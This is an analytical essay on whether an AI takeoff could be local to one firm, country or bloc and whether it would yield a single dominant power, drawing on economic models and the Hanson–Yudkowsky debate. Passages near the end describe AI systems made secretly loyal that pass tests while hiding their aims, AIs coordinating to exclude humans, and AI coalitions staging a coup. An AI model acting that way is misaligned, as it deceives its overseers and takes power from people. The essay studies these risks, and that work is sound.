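In remarks reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, the economist James Miller expected governments to spend trillions on "Manhattan Projects" once cheap emulations were clearly coming. He feared that, although the American and Chinese militaries would both prefer to go slowly and safely, each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did. Hanson answered that there need not be a race to win.

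*International cooperation vs. AI arms race* likewise predicts that the militaries of powerful countries won't leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. It allows for exceptions if the takeoff comes too suddenly, or if the developers hide or move to a country where nobody could seize the project. At the end of 2026 the leading American laboratories were still private companies selling to the public. That isn't strong evidence against Shulman, because none of them had come close to the sort of growth he described.

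Shulman (2011) compared AI with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union needed extensive espionage to get its bomb by 1949. In a fast takeoff, rivals a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured in 2026, a country with a four-year lag like the Soviet one would be about 13 doublings behind, so its AIs' time horizons would be shorter by a factor of about 10,000.

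### From a quarter of world output to more than half

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers economic growth and deliberately leaves out war. He begins with hyperbolic growth, which lets the largest country pull away. A country today can't use extra output to make many more workers, but it could if AI and robots could do people's jobs, and those workers would produce more output. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect such AI to speed up growth very much. He thinks one country could end up with nearly everything only if output eventually doubled every couple of years or faster.

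Because trading partners grow together, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. If the United States, with 25% of world output, withdrew from trade, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it.

Davidson thinks the United States could outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Eight times America's 25% share would be 200%, so the rise has to be applied to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is 1 to 3, and an eightfold rise to 8 to 3 would give the United States a 73% share.

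By the same calculation, any economy that starts with more than a ninth of world output would end with more than half. China and the European Union both start above a ninth, but only one economy can hold more than half. The British case suggests how far a leader's share might rise, but not which economy would lead.

### The price of leaving

A country with more than half of world output would still depend on foreign suppliers. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third, so the leader keeps the same share of world output and is free to grow faster than the rest. Because both sides know this, the leader might not have to end trade. It could negotiate a deal that spares everyone the loss but still lets it outgrow the others. It could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its output never falls but grows more slowly for a while.

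This bargaining position depends on both sides losing the same fraction of their output. Suppose the leader has 60 units of output and the other countries have 40, but the others are home to the firms that make the machines for printing advanced chips. If the leader loses two-thirds of its output and the others lose only one-third, the leader has 20 units and the others have about 27. The leader's share drops to 43%, and by Davidson's rule it can no longer outgrow them alone.

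### Copying across borders

Davidson is least sure about diffusion, and thinks it is the best objection to his argument. He points out that DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power per answer. Davidson thinks this announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. Robots and chips would be even harder to protect, since any buyer could take one apart.

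To stop this, a government would have to forbid sales that would make its own country richer. American AI companies would lose much of their revenue, and Chinese companies might take their customers. Davidson therefore expects that after artificial general intelligence arrives, most manufacturing will happen outside the United States, even if American AI directs it, as in his German factory example.

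Davidson sees two main ways a country might make the effort anyway. A small group could seize power, use obedient AIs to run the government and much of the economy, and block any sale that would help others catch up. Or the United States and its allies could exclude authoritarian countries for ideological or security reasons. He thinks the second is probably more likely, and that export controls on AI chips are already a step towards it. If China led in AI, it could form its own bloc.

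A bloc might also worry about setting a precedent for its own breakup. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises might hold a bloc together. A single country faces less risk of such a split, because its government can stop half the economy from leaving.

### A head start of six months

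One reader of the essay thought Davidson had overrated diffusion, because spies and engineers who take foreign products apart work at human speed. If the leader's economy ran a hundred times faster than normal, a product that took a rival a year to copy would be obsolete by the time the copy was ready. Davidson replied that rivals would have AI too, and that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, since a copier starts with more clues.

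The reader was imagining a country months ahead of the others in an intelligence explosion, with much better AI than the rest. Davidson accepted that this could matter. He estimated that during a very fast intelligence explosion in AI software, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. German firms relying on six-month-old AI might then be too slow to catch up.

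The reader then argued that with such a lead, even a country like Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. The table shows how fast a country's physical capital would have to double to reach half of the world's total in six months if other countries' capital did not grow.

| Starting share | Growth needed to reach half | Doublings | Required doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
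| 0.5%, roughly Israel's share of world output | 199-fold | 7.6 | 24 days |
| 5% | 19-fold | 4.2 | 6 weeks |
| 25%, the American share of world output | 3-fold | 1.6 | just under 4 months |

A country fifty times smaller needs doublings about five times as fast. But even the doubling time in the American row is much shorter than the one year that Davidson expects soon after artificial general intelligence arrives. The reader expected factories and robots to start multiplying while the software was still improving, but Davidson thought the industrial expansion might take many years, which would give other countries time to get AI almost as good.

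The reader also conceded that if Israel had 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States had ten times as much, the Americans would probably catch up quickly. Davidson added that companies like ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, could refuse a bad deal and wait six months to deal with the runner-up. The reader thought a superintelligent AI could get around this by hacking ASML, buying it or hiring its suppliers.

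### Sunlight that nobody owns

The other route to dominance that Davidson describes is to seize resources that nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined. He doesn't claim to know whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of this energy or could use its head start to get more than 90%.

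Even if countries divided the solar system's energy in proportion to their output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose one country reaches 90% of world output just as technology approaches its limits. Other countries would normally catch up as the leader's growth slowed. But if the leader had already claimed 90% of the energy, the others would have only a tenth of it between them, even after matching the leader's technology.

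### RAND's two blocs

At the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled when an early lead in general AI fades and when it feeds on itself. A leading bloc and a following one differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have and how much capital they have built up. In simplified notation, let T be the gap in AI technology and U the gap in use, both in logarithms, so that zero means equality. After the initial head start, and while hardware is plentiful,

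dT/dt = aT + bU

dU/dt = cT + eU

If a is negative, technology spreads to the follower and the gap tends to close. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader make even better AI, and the gap widens by itself. b measures how much the leader learns from using AI more, and c measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. In Sytsma's simulations, e is always negative because the follower tends to catch up in using AI.

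The lead can grow even if a and e are both negative, as long as b × c is larger than a × e. Suppose each gap would shrink at 20% a year on its own, so a and e are both −0.2 and a × e is 0.04. The lead then shrinks if b and c are both 0.1, because their product is 0.01, but grows if they are both 0.3, because their product is 0.09. When hardware is scarce, a slower loop takes over, in which the leader spends its extra income on chips, runs more AI on them, learns from the experience and gets richer.

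Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The table shows how many runs had an income gap of at least a hundredfold after 20 years. If two blocs had equal populations, a gap that large would give the leader at least 99% of their combined income.

| Leader's head start | Gap eventually closes | Hundredfold gap if investment adjusts quickly | Hundredfold gap if it adjusts slowly |
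|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes the gap larger but hardly affects whether it closes. In the runs where the gap was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold, the leader's income averaged only about 30% higher after 20 years.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, and he doesn't present them as forecasts. He drew *a* uniformly between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in about five eighths of the runs, which therefore assumed from the outset that a technology gap widens by itself. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Nearly four fifths of them ended in such a gap, compared with about one in twenty of the other runs.

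The top of the range is based on the assumptions that automated research makes software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. The second assumption is about diffusion, the part Davidson was least sure of. The model leaves out trade in goods and services between the blocs, so in it American AI can't make a German factory more productive. It also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers.

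Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of those with it. Acting early generally helped more than acting forcefully later. With a fifth of the leader's income, the follower could impose such restrictions only if it controlled something the leader couldn't replace, such as chipmaking machines.

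### A second Great Divergence

Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the period when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could cause another. It mostly compares AI investment, performance and adoption in different countries. From 2013 to 2024, for example, private investment in AI was more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union. The EU's share of world output had already fallen from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025.

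The paper also collects estimates of how much AI will raise output. Most cover about ten years, and they range from about 1% to 45%. The economists argue that the lowest estimates already look too small, because investment in AI added 1.3% to American output at an annual rate in the first half of 2025. But building a data centre counts towards output whether or not the centre later makes anyone more productive, so this figure is weak evidence about the long-run effect.

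Even the highest of these estimates falls well short of a local takeoff. If AI raised American output by 45% and no other country's, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to about 33%. The paper cites a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which AI can do every human job and the economy grows by at least 45% a year. If the United States grew by 45% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would pass half of world output in a little over three years. But the economists exclude AI of that kind from their analysis, so they don't address the case in which one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

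### Ten years behind

Poorer countries could fall far behind even if nobody tried to exclude them. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) starts with the example of Mali. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth now, even though the technology of the industrial revolution eventually arrived there.

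The post gives several reasons why AI might also arrive late in poorer countries. Rich countries do more of the mental work that AI can automate first. They can also borrow more cheaply to buy machines, and they have more reliable electricity and more managers who can reorganise a firm. Higher wages also make automation more likely to save money. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000.

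Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, turns these reasons into a single delay:

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(poorer country's cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in the poorer country, and their cost halves every three years, they become competitive there about ten years later. This delay roughly fits the history of earlier technologies. Slow adopters got the internet about six years after fast ones and mobile phones about eight years after, and then used them less.

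In the central scenario, AI takes over all the work in the leading economies within 15 years, and their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. Low- and middle-income countries other than China get the same boost of 16 percentage points ten years later. Their incomes end up at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay, since e^(0.16 × 10) is about five. The gap stops widening after 25 years, when both groups have the full boost.

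On these assumptions, average income in the poorer countries, where about two thirds of the world's people live, rises about fivefold in 25 years. But if population shares stay the same, these countries' share of world output falls from about 21% to 6%.

Latham-Proença doesn't estimate how much work AI will take over, and takes the 18% growth rate from another model. If AI does only half of the remaining human work, growth peaks at 7.7% and the delay lowers incomes by a factor of about 1.8. Companies might also adopt AI sooner than they adopted earlier technologies if the returns are very high. The model leaves out trade and capital flows, which could make the gap larger or smaller.

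### Four explanations for a widening gap

| Analysis | Who pulls ahead | Why the gap widens | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A country or bloc with over half of world output | Larger trading areas grow faster | Copying |
| Sytsma | The leader of two blocs | AI improves itself, or its profits pay for more hardware | Diffusion, or early action by the follower |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Countries that invest in AI and adopt it most | Unequal investment, performance and adoption | More investment and faster adoption elsewhere |
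| Latham-Proença | All the leading economies, including China | Poorer countries get the same boost later | Faster adoption, or an end to the boost |

Only Davidson and Sytsma describe something close to a takeoff local to one country or bloc. In Latham-Proença's model, the United States, Europe and China could accelerate together while most of the world's people fell behind.

Davidson and Latham-Proença also seem to disagree about where factories will multiply. Davidson expects AI to spread wherever there are workers and machines for it to direct, while Latham-Proença expects it to reach poor countries late because they lack what it needs. Both could be right, since Germany has factories that American AI could improve immediately, whereas Mali has few. AI could therefore spread quickly among industrial countries, making it hard for any one of them to get ahead of the others, but reach the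 rest of the world slowly.

### Chips and export controls

China is much further behind the United States in large computing sites than in AI models. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

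A fourteenfold difference is nearly four doublings, or almost three years of growth at the recent rate for the world's new AI computing capacity. In December, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a country can spread its chips over many smaller sites. But they are consistent with models crossing borders much more easily than chips do.

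American export controls restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China. They do less to keep knowledge from reaching Chinese companies, for example through published research or training on an American model's answers. So a Chinese company may be able to build a model almost as good as the leader's but lack the chips to run many copies of it.

An advantage in chips matters more as AI does more of the research. If two countries have the same model but one has ten times as many chips, that country can run ten times as many AI researchers. It may also make discoveries faster because it has more chips for experiments. Export controls on chips can therefore preserve a country's lead in AI labour after its lead in models has gone.

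The controls also give Chinese developers a reason to buy from Huawei, which then has more money to improve its chips. Forethought expects that China, as it builds its own supply chain, will benefit from the discoveries of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. How long the controls hold China back depends on how quickly it can build that supply chain. If a takeoff happens before then, even a temporary chip shortage could decide which country leads it.

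### When a country acts as one

In a takeoff, one country could outgrow the rest of the world without any of its firms outgrowing the others, if knowledge and equipment move freely inside its border but slowly across it. Export controls stop Nvidia from selling some chips in China, but any American laboratory can still buy them. American laboratories also hire each other's staff and use the same cloud companies and power grids.

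The firms don't have to want their country to outgrow the others, and they may work against it, since each gains by selling to foreign customers even if those sales help other countries keep up. American policy is mixed. The government restricts chip exports to China, but the Council of Economic Advisers describes a plan to achieve dominance through technology exports and praises Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members range from Japan to Qatar. Selling widely to partners while excluding a rival might help a bloc outgrow that rival, but it makes it harder for the United States to outgrow its partners.

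The location of the factories would matter too. If American companies owned robot factories in Germany, the output would count as German and the German government could tax it. The reader who argued with Davidson compared this to the factories and railways that Europeans built in their colonies, which did little to give local people power. Davidson agreed that the comparison was chilling, but still thought governments might keep much of the gains by taxing activity on their territory.

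A country can act as a single actor if its government can stop its firms from making profitable sales abroad. This is easiest for a few physical products, such as chips, that only a few companies make. Controlling every sale of AI services would be much harder while several laboratories competed for customers. It would be easier if the government took over the leading project, as Shulman expected, or if one company merged with the state. The takeoff could then be local to one project as well as to one country.

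## Why a local takeoff and a single dominant power are separate questions

A company or country can outgrow the rest of the world without ruling it. In world A, one firm ends up with 85% of world output, but everyone else still produces more than the whole world did at the start. They may also have nuclear weapons or own the power stations that supply the firm. In world B, no firm's share changes, but somebody could still come to rule the world by gaining control of enough armies.

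Locality describes who grows during a takeoff. That growth only partly determines whether one actor ends up with decisive power, because the outcome also depends on weapons, laws, alliances and what the leader wants.

### The option of taking over

Hanson's "Total Tech Wars" (29 November 2008, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky) replied to Yudkowsky's example of a state that gets emulated researchers a day before its rivals. Hanson pointed out that every new technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can call it a race or a war. In his sense, a war becomes total when people believe that the other side will accept only complete victory and that one side's gain is the other's loss. They then refuse to cooperate, suppress disagreement at home and devote everything to growing and fighting. They may not attack for years, because the best strategy is sometimes to grow in isolation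 and turn the gains into military power for a final blow.

From the outside, that strategy would look much like a local takeoff. Hanson worried that people could talk themselves into it, since "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". He wanted firms that develop brain emulations to seek ordinary profits and to let themselves depend on one another. He also thought governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

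Yudkowsky found the phrase "total tech war" inflammatory and inaccurate, and answered the next day with "Singletons Rule OK". He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that, other things being equal, tends to give a single actor the option of becoming a singleton. The option comes from the technology, but whether the actor uses it, and whether it then harms anyone, depends on the actor.

LessWrong's reference entry *Singleton* says that the single decision-maker at the top of a singleton can control its domain effectively and prevent threats to its supremacy. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) treats a world government as one of many types of singleton, all of which can solve global coordination problems. A singleton is a unipolar outcome, but it need not be a dictatorship. Yudkowsky's examples included a superintelligent AI with nanotechnology that nobody else has, a federated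 world government with its own military, and a "galactic operating system" under the control of an 80% majority vote.

Readers disagreed about what counts as a singleton in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008). One thought that a hundred well-armed neighbours could stop a future torturer without any central power. Another replied that a widely shared moral code, with provisions for spreading and defending it, was one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton. The first reader answered that, in that case, we already live in a singleton and nobody will mind keeping it. A third reader was terrified of absolute power, even under a democratic constitution, and preferred rival powers and many casualties because these at least left a chance of freedom later.

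Yudkowsky wanted something close to a singleton. He expected a world of many independent powers to waste vast resources on defence and on a race to grab the universe's energy, and to have no way to stop slavery in some remote star system. If no AI could improve fast enough to pull ahead, he would have sought a singleton without a local takeoff, by trying to get emulated people to set up a common constitution under majority control.

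Yudkowsky's distinction between having the option to take over and using it matters most when people hold the power. He imagined an AI without human values that gets nanotechnology first. If it values sharing and trading at 10 units and taking over the universe at 1,000, it will take over. For an AI like that, a large enough lead nearly amounts to domination, so anyone who expects the leader to have such aims has good reason to treat a local takeoff as the main danger.

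Hanson accepted that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, but he thought that a project which announces that its AI will take over the world has in effect declared war on everyone else, even if its plan is kind. Even so, he said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions. Yudkowsky objected that he cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket, and that someone fighting a total war ought to stab somebody at some point. Hanson replied by comparing such a project to a person who means to step on an ant and badly underestimates what the ant can do in return. They disagreed more about the harm that planning for a decisive lead would cause if the lead never came than about what to do with one.

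### The four combinations

| | One actor ends up with decisive power | Several actors keep decisive power |
|---|---|---|
| Local takeoff | An AI outgrows the world in weeks and disarms everyone else | A government breaks up the leading company, or the leader gives its advantage away |
| Global takeoff | Equal blocs form a world government, or one of them conquers the rest | Many firms, countries and AIs grow together and trade under common rules |

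Most of the 2008 debate compared the classic foom, a local takeoff with a single winner, with Hanson's economy of emulations, a global takeoff with many winners. This made it easy to treat locality and domination as one subject.

A local takeoff can end with several powers if somebody stops the leader. Suppose the company in world A passes half of world output in the eighteenth month, and its government splits it into ten independent companies, each with about 5%. The growth was still local, but none of the companies has decisive power. The government has to act while it can still make the original company obey, which may be hard if that company's AI already runs the government's computers.

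The leader could also share what it has. If the firm in world A published all its designs at the end of the second year, others might grow as fast as it did from then on, but the firm would still have 85% of the total. Sharing knowledge stops a lead from growing, but only sharing factories, chips or ownership takes much of it away quickly. Hanson suggested in "Wrapping Up" that developers who fear an unequal race could exchange shares in one another beforehand. If ten laboratories each owned a tenth of all ten, their owners would get the same money whichever laboratory won, but the winner's managers would still be in charge.

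A leader that could dominate the world but chooses not to can still change its mind, so the outcome remains unipolar until others catch up. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson said he would make no sudden moves, think very carefully and take advice. Yudkowsky hoped for a superintelligence that would set up better rules for the world, fade into the background and finally shut itself down when nobody needed it, though he said he would not program this preference directly into an AI. One reader of "Singletons Rule OK" argued that a singleton can at least dissolve itself, whereas nobody can recall a wave of self-copying colonists once it has left.

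A global takeoff can end with one power if the participants choose to unite. Suppose ten blocs each have 10% of world output and all double it every month. If they transfer their armies to a common government, the world has a singleton although no bloc has outgrown another. If six of them merge against the other four, the new bloc has 60% of world output, which by Davidson's rule for countries is enough to outgrow the rest.

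Conquest could have the same result. In a discussion of Kokotajlo's work, one reader distinguished a broad advantage, spread across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, which is overwhelming in a single important capability. A bloc with 10% of world output and the only working defence against nuclear missiles would have a tall advantage, and its rivals might surrender even if they were growing just as fast.

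### Bostrom's comparison of two lengths of time

Bostrom connected takeoff speed with domination in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between projects to judge whether the leading project would get such an advantage.

If the second project is three months behind the first and a takeoff lasts two weeks, the first project finishes its takeoff about two and a half months before the second begins. If a takeoff lasts ten years, the second project begins when the first has barely started, and other projects probably join them. Bostrom thought that a takeoff of hours, days or weeks would almost certainly leave one project with no close rival, while one of many years or decades would probably involve several projects. He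 thought either outcome was possible in a takeoff of intermediate length.

The comparison works best at the extremes. In between, two projects can be taking off at the same time and still be far apart in capability. If a takeoff lasts a year with capability doubling every month, and the second project starts three months after the first, their takeoffs overlap for nine months, but the first is eight times as capable throughout. Whether that lead is decisive depends on what the capability is for. An eightfold lead in designing advertisements, for example, wouldn't give a project power over everyone else.

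The argument also assumes that the leader can finish its takeoff on its own. If it needs new chips halfway through, the relevant gap is the time until its suppliers have another customer whose AI is nearly as good.

Bostrom distinguished between having a decisive advantage and using it. He discussed the United States, which had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It is doubtful that this monopoly was decisive, since the first bombs were few and hard to deliver, but the American government didn't try to use it to dominate other countries. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Bostrom expected an AI to be less hesitant than a government to use such an advantage, because it would have fewer internal disagreements and human inhibitions.

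### A decisive advantage without a fast takeoff

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019) argues that people who expected no single project to pull away by itself were too quick to rule out a single dominant power. Kokotajlo had repeatedly heard them predict something more like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth spread among many projects through trade and theft. They concluded that other projects would always be nearly as powerful as the leader, and that coalitions would form to balance it.

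Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, gives a clearer version of his argument from two years earlier and describes a flaw he had found in it. He defines a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. For much of history, a country with technology 30 years ahead of its rivals' could not have conquered the world, but he thinks it plausibly could have during and after the Industrial Revolution. He infers that when progress speeds up, the lead needed to conquer the world gets proportionally shorter. In a soft takeoff it would be between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that length are fairly common.

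The leader would then have to keep its lead for a few years, and Kokotajlo thought it had a reasonable chance of doing so. Nobody conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution, but spies and imitators had decades to steal ideas and whole economies to steal them from. In a soft takeoff, one corporation could hoard its ideas, and its rivals would have only months or years to get them. A known leader also attracts money and talented staff, and big companies often lobby for rules that slow their competitors.

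The mistake was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If public research produces 100 ideas a year, a leader with 300 private ideas is three years ahead, because public research would take that long to find as many. If public research then speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 private ideas, as many as a 30-year lead required at the old pace. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as extending one from 3 years to 30 would have been in the twentieth century.

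A leader that relies only on its own discoveries avoids this problem. Kokotajlo compares such a leader to a car that stays three seconds ahead of an identical car as both speed up on the same ramp. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them then grows only a little, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

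The time the leader needs depends on the pace of progress and how much of that progress the leader makes itself. The table shows how long the leader would take to go from 300 private ideas to 3,000 if none leaked.

| Pace of public research | Leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself | Leader finds 30% itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the old pace | 24 years | 6 years |
| 100 times the old pace | 2.4 years | under 8 months |

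In the first cell, the leader gets 1,000 ideas a year from public research and finds 111 of its own, so it needs about 24 years to find 2,700 of its own. Kokotajlo guessed that a single corporation with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. These numbers make that plausible at a hundred times the old pace, but at ten times the old pace the corporation's share of research would have to keep rising.

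The calculation assumes that 3,000 private ideas would still be decisive at any speed. A reader suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky". Another reader thought that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as AI research, which would make hoarding ideas easier than before. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure this would offset the automatic shrinking of the lead. He did think a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier technological revolutions.

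His revised view supports a weaker link between a local takeoff and domination by a single power. He told one reader that, to the extent that a takeoff is distributed, there is a strong force against anyone gaining a decisive advantage. A global takeoff makes a single winner less likely because most of what the leader learns is also available to everyone else. The leader could still gain power in ways that don't depend on its own research.

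To Kokotajlo's surprise, Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress sped up. Christiano thought it much less plausible that a corporation could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company capturing the American government through lobbying and activism, made far more effective by its technology, rather than going to war with it. By then, the company's own AIs would probably have taken it over.

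### Seizing power without outgrowing anyone

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the most detailed account of such a capture. It concerns robots that can replace soldiers and AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Forethought thinks that one person could use these systems to seize a country, even an established democracy, and that the risk remains serious when several companies have AI of similar ability.

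Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policy, and a large workforce to turn up, and any of these people can refuse. An AI that its developers had made loyal to one person could do the same work without being able to refuse. Forethought gives the example of a military that buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the commander-in-chief's orders must come first, and nobody specifies what the robots should do if those orders are illegal. The robots then help with a coup because they have no clear instruction to refuse.

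A president could stage a coup with an army of obedient robots without having any lead in AI. Every country could have equally good robots, and ten companies could have built them. Forethought recommends buying from several companies, which would make it harder for one developer to control the army. But that wouldn't help if all the robots obeyed the same president, so Forethought also recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

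AI systems can also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company might replace the research staff with obedient AI systems, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to its successor and behave perfectly in every test, until an army bought one of the systems and put it in charge of weapons. In 2025 researchers could already train AI to hide its aims, though only in basic ways that were easy to discover. Forethought expects detection methods to improve too, but can't say whether they will stay ahead of the methods for hiding aims.

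A growth lead matters more when a small group has exclusive access to the most capable AI. Such a group could discover weaknesses in many military systems at once, or develop new weapons without hiring people who might report the work. A leading laboratory is in a better position to do this, and to hide secret loyalties in its models from auditors whose AI is weaker. So a local takeoff makes coups easier, but access can be just as exclusive inside one of five equal laboratories, for example if only the chief executive can use a model with the safeguards removed.

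The group could also seize power with only part of an army. According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. With a robot army, it might be enough to control a tenth of the machines and disrupt the rest for an hour.

If the United States, China and Europe all had AI of similar ability, a coup in the United States would make one person very powerful, but the world would still have several powers. Forethought worries that rapid AI development could give one country extreme dominance, and that whoever then seized that country could go on to control the rest of the world. That path combines a takeoff local to one country with a coup inside it. Other paths to a single world ruler would need a war, or coups in several countries by AI systems with the same secret loyalty. Such coups are possible in principle if the countries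 all buy their AI from one supplier.

### AIs as a group

Yudkowsky had argued in his post on locality that a takeoff could be global among AIs and still leave people behind. In a December 2008 reply to "Wrapping Up", he told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group wouldn't race ahead of people. He said that AIs with no innate concern for human life would all gain by excluding slow, defenceless and unproductive humans from the system.

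Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions such as property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves. An AI that helped to strip people of their property would weaken the rules that protected its own. He thought it would be hard to coordinate an attack on humans while preserving those institutions, and he questioned the assumption that AIs would be purely selfish. Two days later, in "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?", he argued that even if they were, economists understand well enough how selfish creatures cooperate. A society of selfish creatures would have to spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more.

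Yudkowsky thought that people depend on a sense of honour because they can't watch everyone who might cheat them. He thought AIs could monitor all their investments at once and inspect one another's source code, so he expected them to have no trouble agreeing to exclude people.

The two disagree about whether AIs could deny people property rights without making other AIs worry about losing their own. Dominant groups have often kept reliable property rights for their members while denying them to outsiders, which counts against Hanson. This is harder when the group is unsure who will be an outsider next. Old AIs that expect faster ones to replace them might want strong protection for the slow and unproductive. But if AIs can verify one another's intentions by reading code, they may not need existing institutions.

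Hanson expected people to get only a tiny fraction of a vast future income. In "Two Visions of Heritage", he wrote that nobody would enforce a system that gave almost all of that income to a few ancient owners, but he expected more limited rights, such as those to land or sunlight, to survive and provide that fraction. Even a very small fraction could make people rich. If output doubled every month for two years, a hundred-thousandth of it would be about 170 times what the world produces now. But people would receive that income only as long as the AIs chose to keep paying it.

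In the comments on his 2021 review, Kokotajlo later described a more political version, in which powerful AI systems decide the time has come to defect together and form a coalition that puts them, not people, in charge. He calls this a coup or revolution. No single AI has to outgrow the others first. If the coalition holds together, the outcome is unipolar, with the coalition as the dominant power. If it breaks up, power is split among many actors, none of them human.

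### Slowing down in 2026

In late 2026 the heads of the leading American AI laboratories proposed limits on their companies' progress. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

In November he followed this with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories with access like that of employees, and government power to block risky training. He would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) lists this proposal in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

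OpenAI was at most three weeks behind Anthropic in November, so with the waiting period it would probably match a new Anthropic model before Anthropic could use that model for research. If both companies had to wait, their order might not change, but the leader would have a smaller advantage. Suppose capability doubled every 30 days without the rule and every 90 days with it. Under the rule, a company 90 days ahead would be twice as capable as its rival instead of eight times as capable. The rule would make a takeoff local to one American company less likely, whatever the company meant to do with its models.

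Testing and evaluators mainly affect how a laboratory uses a lead. Evaluators with broad access might notice that a chief executive had a private model without safeguards, or that a laboratory's AI was giving its successors a hidden loyalty, but neither discovery would help a rival catch up. Government power to block training could affect either the lead or its use, depending on whom the government blocks. If the government stopped every laboratory but one, it would give that laboratory the kind of lead the power was meant to control.

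A leader can also slow down unilaterally. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training. If a rival is three weeks behind, a laboratory that waits a month on its own may lose its lead.

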